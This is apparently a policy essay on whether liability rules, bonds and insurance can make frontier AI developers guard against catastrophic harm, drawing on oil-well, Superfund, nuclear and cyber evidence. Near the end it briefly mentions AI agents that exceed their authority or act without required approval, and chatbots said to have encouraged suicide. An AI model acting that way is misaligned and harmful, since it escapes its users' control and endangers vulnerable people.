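Suppose a certain kind of failure causes a thousand minor accidents for every catastrophe, and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. If courts added $1 billion to the damages for each minor accident, the added damages would average $1 trillion per catastrophe. Developers would pay them in instalments that a large company can afford, starting before the catastrophe happened. A developer would then have the same reason to prevent this kind of failure as if it could pay for the catastrophe itself.

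A developer might respond by preventing minor accidents while leaving the catastrophic risk unchanged. To address this, Weil would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective way of preventing the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger risk. A court would have to judge how closely the two are connected, possibly with no example of the larger harm to study.

The proposal also depends on smaller accidents happening. Weil concedes that it would not work well if they are rare, or if the people running AI companies expect them to be rare, because a developer that foresees no lawsuits over such accidents has no reason to fear the extra damages. He was unsure whether any politically viable policy would do much about risks that come without smaller accidents. These risks most need a substitute for disaster, because an industry with no small accidents has no other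 early lesson.

### A compulsory policy for catastrophes

In the 2025 article, Trout proposes requiring the few frontier developers to carry at least about $2 billion of insurance for named catastrophic risks before any accident happens. The insurer could not exclude the failure of critical infrastructure, or harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It would need a high rating for financial strength, and a developer could not meet the requirement through a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company.

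Trout contrasts this with a weaker insurance mandate of around $100 million that would apply to many companies and cover a wide range of everyday harms. Insurers would compete for that business, exclude catastrophes where they could, and wait for claims to learn what to charge. The largest developers would insure themselves.

The deep mandate has the opposite problem, because ordinary insurers might refuse to sell it. After talking to insurers, Trout expects a few of them to offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, for roughly 6–10% of the maximum payout a year, and expects the market to fail much beyond $500 million. He would therefore press developers to form a mutual, which could return surplus premiums to them and borrow their engineers to study the risk. If the developers failed to agree, the government could force insurers to provide the cover jointly, at a higher price.

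Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance business that could gain from a law making developers buy insurance. He discloses the job and says the company did not fund the research, which two non-profit AI research organisations supported. He made much the same case in 2024, when he described himself as an independent researcher. The argument should be judged on its merits, but his confidence in insurers needs support from people with less at stake.

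In the worked example, where the possible harm is $100 billion, the programme that halves the risk would reduce a fair premium for $2 billion of cover by only $10 million a year. Even if the insurer charged 6–10% of the maximum payout, the whole premium would be $120–200 million, so waiving all of it would at best just cover the programme's cost. For harms on that scale, the premium alone would not change the developer's decision.

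The proposal therefore has to rely on the insurer's other powers. With $2 billion to lose and no past claims to learn from, an insurer would have good reason to employ people to study AI catastrophes all year round. Since no frontier developer could operate legally without cover, the insurer could also require precautions, much as a licensing agency can. But a mutual might not refuse cover to one of the few companies that own it. Trout's financial rating requirement is meant to help the mutual resist pressure to underprice the risk, but doesn't guarantee that it would turn an owner away.

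His 2024 version went further on liability. Developers would be strictly liable for events that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have, and nobody else could be sued for them. A cap would keep the risk insurable. He wanted the cap well above what developers could pay themselves, but doubted that raising it much beyond, say, $200 billion would make them any more careful.

### Why regulation might still come first

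Before Trout's longer article, van der Merwe and colleagues gave tort law an "important, albeit subsidiary" role in governing frontier AI. They would probably choose agency regulation over lawsuits if they had to pick one. They accept Shavell's point that a company has no financial reason to avoid harms beyond its ability to pay, and add that judges sometimes limit liability for enormous harms because they think full liability would be unfair.

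Many harms would never lead to a successful lawsuit. Someone whose bank password is stolen with the help of an AI system may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which company made it. Election interference may leave no one with an injury a court can compensate. Cases can also take years or decades to reach a judgment, and most viable claims settle first, so courts may be slow to tell developers what reasonable care means.

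Liability can also discourage a company from learning about its own risks. If a developer investigates a danger and records its findings, a victim may later use the record to show negligence, so it may be cheaper not to investigate. This matters especially for keeping up attention in years without a disaster, because the company's future staff would need those records. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could require such investigations, treat them as evidence of care, or replace negligence with strict liability for some risks.

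They still want tort law to fill the gap until regulators act, and to operate alongside regulation afterwards. Courts can consider new technology case by case, and many courts may be harder for an industry to influence than one agency. A developer can meet every official requirement and still lose a lawsuit, which gives it a reason to do more than the minimum. They also think insurance premiums could influence companies more reliably than the distant threat of a lawsuit, though they doubt that insurers could cover these risks.

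Trout does not present insurance as a full substitute for regulation either. He differs mainly in how much he expects of insurers, who he thinks might currently do the job better than public institutions. The case for relying on insurers is strongest where the state cannot see how careful a firm is, as Shavell's 2005 model assumes. Nearly all the expertise in frontier AI is inside the developers, so insurers and government inspectors would start at the same disadvantage. Insurers might overcome it sooner because they have their own money at stake and can refuse cover. But a law giving government inspectors access to the developers would weaken that part of the case for insurance, and the law would apply to harms of any size.

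## Does financial exposure reduce accidents?

Shavell's model predicts that a company will take more care when it has more to lose. This is hard to test because legislators who make an industry pay for its accidents often tighten the safety rules at the same time. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, for example, the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 increased tanker owners' liability and required new tankers to have double hulls. If fewer ships leaked oil in later years, the double hulls could be the only reason.

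Natural experiments provide better evidence. In these, a law or court ruling changes what some people stand to lose but leaves similar people unaffected, so researchers can compare the two groups. Economists have found such cases among Texas oil wells, American factories and nineteenth-century banks.

### Oil wells in Texas

When an oil or gas well stops producing, the operator has to plug it to prevent leaks. If the operator goes bankrupt first, the well becomes an "orphan" and the state may have to pay for the plugging. In 2001 the Texas legislature required every operator to post a bond, which is money, or a guarantor's promise of money, that the state can take if the operator abandons its wells. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) used this rule to measure what happens when companies can't escape their debts as easily through bankruptcy.

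Many of these companies had little to lose. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* covers 8,235 companies that produced oil or gas in Texas between March 1996 and February 2002. The smallest fifth each took in less than about $27,000 a year in 2010 prices, while the largest company took in over $2 billion. The firms that sold the new cover based their prices on an operator's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), a short summary of the research. A poor company with a bad record therefore had to start paying for its risk in advance.

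The rule took effect in March 2002, but each operator had to comply only when it next renewed its annual licence. The Texas Railroad Commission, which regulates the state's oil industry, assigned the renewal months, and operators could not change them. During the changeover year, Boomhower could therefore compare operators that already needed a bond with similar ones that did not yet. Large companies provided another comparison, because they generally had enough assets to pay for cleanup with or without a bond.

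The smallest companies left the industry in large numbers. For companies already producing before 1997, the table shows the percentage that left each year.

| Year starting in March | All companies | Smallest fifth | Largest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 6.7% | 10.0% | 5.3% |
| 2001 | 9.2% | 16.5% | 7.0% |
| 2002 (bonds introduced) | 14.9% | 28.3% | 7.1% |
| 2003 | 5.5% | 8.4% | 4.3% |
| 2004 | 5.8% | 9.4% | 4.8% |

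Exits among the smallest companies had already risen in the year before the changeover, perhaps because some owners gave up once the law had passed. Boomhower estimates that the rule added about five to seven percentage points to the exit rate across all companies, after allowing for oil prices and the season. Small companies also produced about 5% less once they needed a bond. In the three years before and the three years after the changeover, renewing a licence made no measurable difference to their output.

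Smaller operators gave up some of their better sites too. Among the smallest three-fifths of companies, 12.8% of high-quality leases went to a new operator during the changeover, compared with 3.9% in neighbouring years. Most of the production moved to larger companies with better environmental records.

Environmental harm fell as well. After the rule took effect, the number of wells orphaned by companies leaving the industry fell from about eight to about two and a half for every hundred leases they operated. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23% on average, and the American Economic Association notes that the improvement came from small drillers, while large ones showed no meaningful change. One would expect this pattern if the bond mattered only to companies that had previously been judgment-proof.

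There is little sign that the rule pushed weak companies out with their wells still unplugged, even though companies could avoid posting a bond by leaving during the changeover. Small companies that left that year orphaned 9.2 wells per hundred leases, close to the average of 8.6 over the five years up to the end of the changeover.

Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes from a well uncontrolled, also fell, by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs, or by 51% when Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison. Texas had 546 rigs operating in April 2001, according to Insurance Journal's *Well-Control Coverage Drying Up for Small, Independents in Oil Patch* (2001). At the earlier rate, those rigs would have had about four blowouts a month, so even the smaller reduction would mean about two fewer.

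Of these results, the one on blowouts comes closest to measuring serious accidents, but it is the least certain. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual companies, so nobody can check whether blowouts fell mainly among the small operators that the bond affected. Eight other changes to the commission's rules in 2001 and 2002 were mostly procedural and are unlikely to explain the fall in blowouts.

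Trouble in the insurance market is a more plausible rival explanation. In August 2001, two months after the law passed, Insurance Journal quoted an insurance agent who saw a problem developing for smaller operators, especially drilling contractors. If some of them lost their cover for the cost of controlling a runaway well, they had another reason to be careful or to quit. The Louisiana comparison controls for this only if insurers treated both states alike.

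Even if the bond caused the whole improvement, it may not have made any particular driller more careful. The companies with the worst environmental records left, and better ones took over much of the production. People living near a well benefit either way. But a rule that works mainly by removing bad operators may do less in an industry with few companies, where regulators and customers would be reluctant to lose any of them.

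### Factories with protected parents

A 1998 US Supreme Court ruling provides the opposite test, because it reduced some companies' financial exposure. The case concerned Superfund, a law Congress passed in 1980 after chemicals seeped out of an old industrial dump at Love Canal in Niagara Falls. Superfund makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, even sites that closed long ago. The average cleanup costs $43 million, and the one at Love Canal took 21 years and cost $400 million.

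The law did not make clear when a parent company had to pay for a bankrupt subsidiary's pollution. Federal appeals courts in some regions held the parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or, under the broadest test, had the power to control it. Courts in other regions made the parent pay only if it had abused the corporate form, for instance through fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests and held that a parent that had not abused the corporate form had to pay only if it had run the polluting facility itself.

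In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2020) compared plants in regions where the ruling gave parents new protection with plants in regions that already had the narrow rule. They used the pollution figures that plants reported to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from 1994 to 2003. The sample contains 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. The strictest comparisons allow for national changes in the use of each chemical. They are also between plants with the same parent, so a company-wide cost-cutting drive would not explain the result.

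In the five years after the ruling, plants with newly protected parent companies released about 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground than the comparison plants. The increase was around 17% where the parent was publicly traded. Releases of chemicals known to harm people rose about as much as releases of other chemicals. Plants with no parent company, which the ruling should not have affected, showed no increase.

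The ruling appears to have made plants 15–17% less likely to change their production processes in ways that reduce waste, for example by modifying equipment. Plants did not cut back on improvements to operating practices, such as better record-keeping and maintenance schedules. The extra pollution does not seem to have come from extra production, since neither output nor employment changed measurably.

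The effects were concentrated among financially weaker subsidiaries, where a parent's liability matters most. Investors also seem to have expected the case to benefit parents financially. In the week or two around the Supreme Court hearing, shares of parents with more plants in the affected regions outperformed those of less exposed parents by about 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points, after adjusting for market movements. Prices did not respond to the decision itself, perhaps because the judges' questions had already suggested the outcome.

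The size of the pollution increase is less certain than its direction. In nearly 85% of the records, a plant released none of the chemical into the ground. To include these zeros, Akey and Appel added one to the number of pounds before taking the logarithm. *Count (and count-like) data in finance* (Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw, 2022) shows that results from this common method have no natural interpretation and can even have the wrong sign.

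Akey and Appel obtained similar results when they added 1,000 instead of one, and when they looked only at plants that had already polluted the ground in 1997. These checks help, but they use the same basic method. The fall in waste-reducing engineering is more convincing because it depends only on whether a plant took a measure. Plants also report their own figures, and most ground pollution comes from routine disposal rather than accidents. The study is stronger evidence that companies economise on prevention when somebody else may pay than that they have more sudden disasters.

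### Whose money is at risk

A loss to a company may not worry the people who run it. In New England after the Civil War, new marital property laws reduced the personal liability of bankers who married afterwards, while bankers with older marriages kept their previous exposure. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, used this difference to study how banks behaved between 1867 and 1880.

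Banks whose managers had the new protection relied more on borrowed money, delayed admitting losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873–78. The effects were strongest among the bankers whose liability had fallen most. Age would not easily explain that pattern, although bankers who married after a law were probably younger on average, and younger managers might take more risks anyway.

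Modern executives rarely risk their household savings in this way, and their pay can encourage them to gamble. Akey and Appel found that the increase in pollution after the *Bestfoods* ruling came from companies whose executives gained more when the share price became more volatile. An executive with stock options, for example, profits if a gamble succeeds but loses much less than the shareholders if it fails. Higher corporate liability might have little effect on such an executive, particularly if the company would have to pay only after they had left.

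Executives can also take money out of a company before it fails. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* describes Weatherly, an oil company that said it could not find the money to plug its wells. In the year before its bankruptcy, it paid its top executives a combined $8.6 million. A large enough bond would have set aside money for plugging the wells first. This is an advantage of bonds over lawsuits, which can only recover what the company has left.

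### Escaping the bill

Companies can reduce what they expect to pay by preventing harm or by shifting liability to someone else. If shifting it is cheaper, higher liability may change little except who is liable. As Akey and Appel note, Ringleb and Wiggins argued in 1990 that the risk of large liabilities gives companies a reason to split off parts of their business. After such a split, the hazardous work continues under an owner with less money to lose.

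Something similar happens to ageing oil wells. Large companies often make the biggest profits from a field and sell the wells as production falls, after which the wells pass to ever-smaller owners. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry’s Slow Death* reports that many of these owners let the equipment decay while leaks and violations rise sharply. The bonds that states require are so small that owners have little reason to plug the wells and recover the money. When the owners go bankrupt, taxpayers are left with the cleanup.

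Texas's 2001 rule moved wells the other way, towards larger operators. A likely reason is that the bond applied to whoever ran the well. Selling to a company with no assets did not remove the obligation, because the buyer needed a bond too. But this works only while the bond is large enough to matter. Texas still had more than 6,000 orphan wells when the Texas Observer described Weatherly's bankruptcy, and the state expected to spend over $300 million plugging them, or about $50,000 each.

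The *Bestfoods* ruling shows how a legal test can make it easy to avoid blame. A parent company may appoint a subsidiary's directors and approve its budget without becoming liable for the subsidiary's pollution, but it may have to pay if one of its own employees takes direct control of the plant. A cautious lawyer might advise the parent to control spending but keep its engineers away from the waste. This would protect the parent from liability, but it would also keep out engineers who might have prevented the pollution.

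Parents may also have left less money in their subsidiaries. After the ruling, the share of affected plants whose payment records put them at high risk of paying late rose by about one percentage point, from around 4%. Akey and Appel suggest two explanations, which could both be true. Parents may have deliberately kept subsidiaries short of money because a subsidiary's failure now cost them less, or the extra pollution may have led to penalties that weakened the subsidiaries. Closures did not clearly increase.

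Earlier research is mixed. Akey and Appel cite Alberini and Austin, who linked strict liability to fewer environmental accidents, and Shapira and Zingales, who argued that companies can know they are liable for pollution and cause it anyway. Both can be right, since a company that expects a lawsuit many years later may find that paying then is cheaper than installing cleaner equipment now.

How easily outsiders can check whether a company is being careful also matters. An inspector can see whether a well has been plugged, so the state knows when to return a bond and when to keep it. The quality of a bank's loans is much harder to judge from outside, and losses may stay hidden until a depression. Putting the manager's own wealth at risk has an advantage here because it influences the one person who knows how the bank makes its loans. Frontier AI safety is more like bank lending than well plugging,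 since most of the expertise is inside the developers.

Insurers can inspect their customers, but Trout cites critics who found that some insurers underpriced risk to win business. In Texas, premiums seem to have reflected an operator's record, which may be one reason the rule worked.

Researchers do not yet know how often insurance makes customers safer. Trout complains that both sides of the debate, himself included, have mostly collected examples of insurers doing well or badly. Such examples are enough to show that insurance can reduce or increase harm, but not which happens more often. The Texas and *Bestfoods* studies have an advantage because they include companies that nobody had singled out as examples.

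### How long the effect lasts

Some responses to a new financial rule happen only once. In Texas, the wave of exits lasted about a year, and then fewer companies left each year than before the rule. The reduction in orphan wells lasted longer. Among small companies, Boomhower found 6.2 fewer orphan wells per hundred leases in a comparison of one year on each side of the changeover, and 6.0 fewer with five years on each side. The one-year figure is imprecise, but there is no sign of the steady decline that Gallagher found in flood insurance.

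This persistence doesn't prove that anyone kept paying attention. If the worst operators leave permanently, harm stays lower even if the remaining ones never think about the rule again. This may be safer than relying on people to stay alert, although careless new companies could enter later unless the bond still keeps them out.

The factory evidence is more informative about attention. In 1997, seventeen years after Superfund became law, plants in regions where parent companies faced broad liability were more likely than plants elsewhere to take measures to reduce waste. When the Supreme Court narrowed that liability the following year, their engineering work declined. Managers who had forgotten about liability would have had no reason to react to the ruling, so financial exposure was apparently still influencing their decisions long after Love Canal left the news.

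Managers at many of these companies, however, had regular reminders of what pollution could cost. Of the more than 900 publicly traded parent companies that Akey and Appel examined, 48% disclosed an ongoing cleanup in their 1997 accounts. None of the three natural experiments tests whether liability would keep a company careful if neither it nor any of its competitors had ever paid for the harm in question. That case is harder, and it is the one that resembles a catastrophe from a new technology.

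The money at risk can also shrink while the rule stays in force. On US federal land, the government set a minimum bond of $25,000 for all of an operator's wells in a state in 1951, and $10,000 for an individual lease in 1960. It then left the amounts unchanged until June 2024, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense (2025), a group that campaigns against wasteful public spending. By 2019, after decades of inflation and rising cleanup costs, the average bond was $2,122 per well, about 3% of the average cleanup cost of $71,000.

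The 2024 correction may not last. In June 2026 the Interior Department announced that it would cut the statewide minimum from $500,000 back to $25,000 (Grant County Beat, *Interior Announces Reforms For Federal Bonding Costs and Waste Rules*, 2026). New Mexico's independent oil producers welcomed the end of what they called "punishing upfront financial barriers". They have a point, because a large bond can keep out worthwhile firms, as Shavell warned. Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026) notes that the proposal would return both minimums to their levels of the 1950s and 1960s. It adds that the department is also asking whether to restore nationwide bonds, which once let an operator cover all its federal wells for $150,000.

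## Can liability and insurance cover the largest harms?

A legislator can work out how large a bond an oil well needs because the cost of plugging one is known, but nobody can do that for a reactor meltdown or a cyberattack that spreads through thousands of companies in a day. The loss might exceed everything the responsible firm owns, and its insurer might also be unable to pay it. Insurers have dealt with several such hazards. The oldest scheme still running covers commercial nuclear power, and Trout modelled his first proposal for AI on it.

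### How the Price-Anderson Act divides the bill

When the US government opened nuclear power to private industry in the 1950s, electricity companies largely refused to build plants without affordable insurance. Trout gives this as part of the reason Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The Act made insurance compulsory and directed the public's claims to the plant's own insurance, so victims would not have to find out which supplier had made a faulty valve. It also limited how much the industry would have to pay.

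The money comes in layers. These are the approximate amounts in force since 2024.

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers, under a policy that every plant site must carry | $500 million per site |
| Second | The owners of all the reactors in the scheme, after an accident anywhere | $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion from some 95 reactors |
| Beyond both | Nobody automatically, though Congress has undertaken to consider further compensation | No fixed amount |

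Owners would pay the second layer in yearly instalments of at most about $25 million per reactor. In 1957 the government backed the private insurance with public money, but Congress later replaced that money with payments from reactor owners.

Suppose an accident does $10 billion of damage outside the plant. Insurers pay the first $500 million, and the owners of 95 reactors share the other $9.5 billion, at $100 million per reactor. An owner whose carelessness caused the accident pays the same amount per reactor as the careful owners. This second layer of coverage therefore raises a lot of money for victims but hardly rewards an owner for running its own plant well. It does give every owner a reason to care how safely the others run theirs, and the operators have their own inspection body to check on this.

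A careless owner would also lose its reactor, which could be worth billions, and the Act does not limit that loss. For many accidents, the loss of the reactor would be a much stronger reason to be careful than the owner's share of the public's claims.

### What nuclear insurers charged, and whether they were right

The first layer of coverage comes from American Nuclear Insurers, a group of insurance companies that pool their money. It inspects each plant and gives it a rating, which can raise the premium. According to Trout, these ratings move with the findings of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, and with a safety index that the industry usually keeps private. So the premium seems to follow the condition of the plant.

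The insurers may also have judged the overall danger better than the government did. A 1981 study calculated that their premiums implied one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation. The leading government-commissioned estimate, from 1975, was one per 20,000 years. Trout cites a 1992 analysis of actual accidents that supported the insurers' estimate, and takes this as evidence that insurers can price a rare catastrophe accurately.

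That is probably too generous. Trout himself noted in 2024 that insurers charge extra when they are unsure of a risk, so part of the premium may have reflected uncertainty rather than a forecast. The 1981 study also appeared two years after Three Mile Island, when one in 20,000 already looked optimistic. About a hundred American reactors have since run for more than forty years without another accident that damaged a reactor core. At one in 400, there should have been around ten. Perhaps the insurers were right about the plants of the 1970s and the plants then became much safer, but the later record doesn't support the insurers' figure.

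The insurers have also priced only a small part of the danger. After inflation, the most they will cover at one site has not grown substantially since 1957, although they now pass less of the risk to other insurers. They can set a premium for the first $500 million without estimating the cost of the worst accident.

Still, a nuclear operator cannot legally run its plant without cover, however long ago the last accident was, whereas a homeowner could drop a flood policy nine dry years after a flood. Inspections of the plant also continue.

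### Is the liability cap a subsidy?

Critics of the Act call the cap a subsidy because operators earn money from the electricity while victims or taxpayers bear any damage beyond about $16 billion. The operators' position resembles that of Shavell's imaginary electricity company, which built a dangerous plant because it had few assets to lose. For the real operators, the law limits potential losses too.

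The size of the subsidy depends mostly on the chance of a severe accident, which nobody knows. Take a hypothetical accident that does $100 billion of damage outside the plant, $84 billion of it above the liability cap. If the chance is one in 20,000 per reactor each year, the cap saves the industry an average of $4.2 million per reactor each year. If it is one in 400, the saving is $210 million, a large share of the several hundred million dollars a big reactor earns each year from electricity. The second figure is certainly too high, because a damaged core need not release much radiation, as Three Mile Island showed. But people who accept different estimates of the danger can reach very different conclusions about the same cap.

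Trout defends the cap by pointing out that even a company with unlimited liability cannot pay more than it has. A law that caps liability well above a company's assets, and requires insurance up to the cap, therefore makes the company face more of the cost than before. Trout adds that without a cap, insurers would charge a prohibitive premium or refuse to sell.

This is a good answer for a small utility but a weaker one for a large utility, whose own share of the public's claims stops at about $158 million for each reactor it owns, even if it could pay many times that. The pool as a whole can pay $16 billion, but no single company has that much at stake when it decides how careful to be. It is hard to say whether large operators have become less careful, because American commercial reactors have operated under the Act from the start and there is no comparison group like Boomhower's oil companies.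 Federal inspectors and the risk of losing a valuable plant may make up for much of the missing liability.

Congress passed the Act before any major accident at an American commercial reactor, but it did so to help an industry that refused to start without protection. AI developers have built very large businesses without first asking for similar protection.

### Cyber insurance made money, but did it make anyone safer?

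Insurance against hacking and computer failure is a closer comparison for AI, because the technology changes fast and one flaw can affect thousands of customers at once. Two attacks of that kind happened in 2017. WannaCry cost insurers about $60 million, and NotPetya, destructive software that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, cost them about $3 billion.

Trout examines the loss ratio, the share of earned premiums that insurers pay out in claims. Insurers usually aim for 40–60%. In 2017 American cyber insurers had a loss ratio of 32.4%, lower than in the years before, and premiums stayed stable until 2019. Among insurers that sell the largest and most complex policies, even the worst-hit rarely paid out more than about 130% of their premiums, and they typically recovered within a year or two. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers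 worldwide and caused insured losses of $400 million to $1.5 billion, again without a large rise in premiums. Trout concludes that insurers have priced catastrophic cyber risk fairly well.

The low 2017 ratio doesn't support such a strong conclusion. It covers only cyber policies, and it was low partly because many of the NotPetya claims fell on other kinds of insurance. The drug company Merck, for example, claimed $1.4 billion under its property policies, which its insurers had not priced with such an attack in mind. The insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied, lost in the New Jersey courts and settled in January 2024.

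Trout acknowledges that insurers also protected themselves with exclusions and low limits on payouts in catastrophic scenarios. He cites one estimate that a cyber event expected once in 250 years would cause $30 billion in insured US losses, and another that a major attack on the United States would cost the economy $1.1 trillion over five years. The estimates measure different losses from different events, but the gap between them suggests that most of the loss from a very severe attack would be uninsured.

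Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff draw a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same market in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). They argue that cyber insurers did little to improve their customers' security and sometimes helped them hide information. The two sides are partly addressing different questions, because an insurer can predict the total cost of next year's claims and make a good profit without knowing which customers are careless. Trout concedes that loss ratios are weak evidence of how accurately insurers price individual customers' policies. For insurance to reward better security, though, a company's own premium would have to fall when its security improved.

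The information problem matters more for keeping attention on safety. If a company's insurer and lawyers have reason to keep findings about a breach confidential, other companies can't learn from it, and the company's own future staff may not either. Van der Merwe and colleagues had the same worry about AI developers' records of their safety investigations.

Loss ratios rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, and insurers quickly raised premiums. Trout blames the COVID-19 pandemic, which moved millions of people to hurried home-working arrangements that criminals could exploit, and notes that both ratios and premiums have since returned to their earlier levels. That explanation seems plausible, but insurers still raised premiums only after the claims arrived.

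### Risks that insurers did not know they had

Life insurers expected pandemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well. They had models based on past epidemics, and European rules required them to hold capital against a pandemic. Insurers that sold business interruption cover, which replaces a company's income when it has to close, took heavy losses. They had not foreseen long lockdowns. Many also believed they had excluded pandemics, but the wording of their policies was unclear and judges read it differently.

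Insurance failed more completely for terrorism. Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in standard commercial policies at no extra charge, even after earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The 11 September attacks caused $32.5 billion in insured losses. Insurers then rushed to exclude terrorism or charge far more to cover it. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the price of each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold.

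Trout concludes from these cases that insurers do well with risks they recognise but cannot measure precisely, and badly with risks that never occurred to them. The distinction is useful, but easier to apply in hindsight. Life insurers were not obviously more imaginative than insurers selling business-interruption cover. Pandemics kill people, so considering them is part of a life insurer's job, whereas a specialist in fires and floods had to think of a virus closing restaurants. A risk from AI could fall on almost any type of policy, so many insurers who specialise in other risks would have to think of it.

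The terrorism case is also some reason to doubt that insurers will stay alert after everyone else has lost interest. Insurers had money at stake and several warnings, but still charged nothing extra until the disaster.

### AI insurance at the end of 2026

With AI, insurers have noticed the risk early. Many of them have responded by trying to avoid it.

Most policies held by businesses that use AI do not mention it. The industry calls this "silent" cover, and it accounts for more than 90% of the AI risks that insurance covers, according to figures from the broker Aon quoted in *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, in the Hindustan Times. It is unclear what these policies will pay for, and Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that silent wording could lead to disputes over claims on several types of policy. Business-interruption insurers were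 in the same position before the pandemic, as were property insurers before NotPetya.

Insurers are now preparing exclusions, clauses that remove a type of loss from a policy. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, described them in July as apparently gearing up. The standard wording comes from Verisk, a company whose policy forms many American insurers use, and which introduced optional exclusions for generative AI this year. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* lists three of them, all for the general liability policies that businesses buy against claims by outsiders:

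- Form CG 40 47 is the broadest. It removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes libel) arising from generative AI.
- Form CG 40 48 removes only the personal and advertising injury.
- Form CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage under the part of the cover that deals with a company's products and finished work.

By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to a review cited in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. That total overstates the change in coverage, because filing an exclusion only gives an insurer the option of using it. Insurers also file forms state by state, so one company can account for dozens of filings, and American International Group (AIG) told reporters that it adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically.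 Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited, and thinks policyholders should worry more about older exclusions, for data breaches or professional services, that an insurer could interpret broadly enough to deny an AI claim.

Large payouts will depend on how insurers word their AI exclusions. An exclusion for claims "arising out of" AI output could remove cover for losses in which AI played only an incidental part, while one for claims "for" a particular loss is narrower. Some definitions of AI also include "similar automated decision-making systems", which could describe a lot of ordinary software.

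Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has objected to AI exclusions. Nick Studer, who runs its broking business, told leading insurers in a letter that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that Marsh would advise clients to look elsewhere. Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty". Marsh makes money by arranging cover, so it has a commercial reason to object, but the history of silent cyber cover suggests that it is right to expect disputes.

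RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) examined AI incidents, American lawsuits, state laws and insurers' filings, and found that businesses are adopting AI quickly while insurance coverage for it remains patchy. Misinformation dominated the incidents, while the lawsuits centered on intellectual property, so the claims that insurers can learn from now have little to do with the catastrophes that people fear most. RAND also identified five ways in which AI could cause accumulation losses, where claims arrive on many different policies at once. Insurance depends on most customers avoiding losses in any given year, but a serious flaw in a widely used model could harm many of them at the same time.

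Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re, which mainly insures other insurers, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. From January 2027, Cowbell plans to sell a policy to small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* says the policy could cover an agent that exceeds its authority or acts without a required approval. But Bloomberg Law found AI policies that cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and others that exclude any "black-box" system the customer cannot explain, which probably rules out all advanced models.

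### What the developers can buy

These policies are very small compared with the revenues of the companies that build the models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Munich Re's full $50 million limit equals less than seven hours of that revenue.

When Anthropic registered in October to sell shares to the public, it warned that any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might not have enough capacity or expertise after a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The National Law Review reports that the company also said it might be unable to get some AI cover on reasonable terms or at all, which could leave it with "potentially significant uninsured losses".

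Lawyers use a share prospectus to list everything that could go wrong, since investors can sue over risks that a company left out, so the passage alone is modest evidence. But people who sell the insurance agree with it. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told reporters that the biggest AI companies are willing to buy billions of dollars of cover, but that cover on this scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Trout's conversations with insurers a year earlier had suggested the same. Both men have an interest in the growth of AI insurance, but that gives them little reason to tell customers that they can't buy it.

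### What the law would make developers pay for

Exposure also depends on what courts and legislatures decide. Since 1996 a federal law, Section 230, has largely shielded American websites from liability for what their users post. According to the Hindustan Times, Moody's Analytics thinks this may help AI companies less, because their systems contribute materially to the content. Families have sued over chatbots that they say encouraged suicide. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, also mentions a suit by a coalition of advocacy groups, which claims that Anthropic and other developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. That suit concerns a danger, while courts generally look for an injury that has already happened.

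Members of Congress have proposed both limiting and expanding AI developers' liability. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act, which would protect developers from civil lawsuits over mistakes made when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their tools, if the developers publish certain information about their models. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defects in them.

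A shield like the one in the RISE Act would leave the professional liable for the mistake, and insurers have begun adding "absolute" AI exclusions to some professional liability policies. A patient could then find that the developer is immune and the doctor uninsured. But the shield's condition would make developers disclose information they might otherwise withhold, which is part of what van der Merwe and colleagues wanted from the law.

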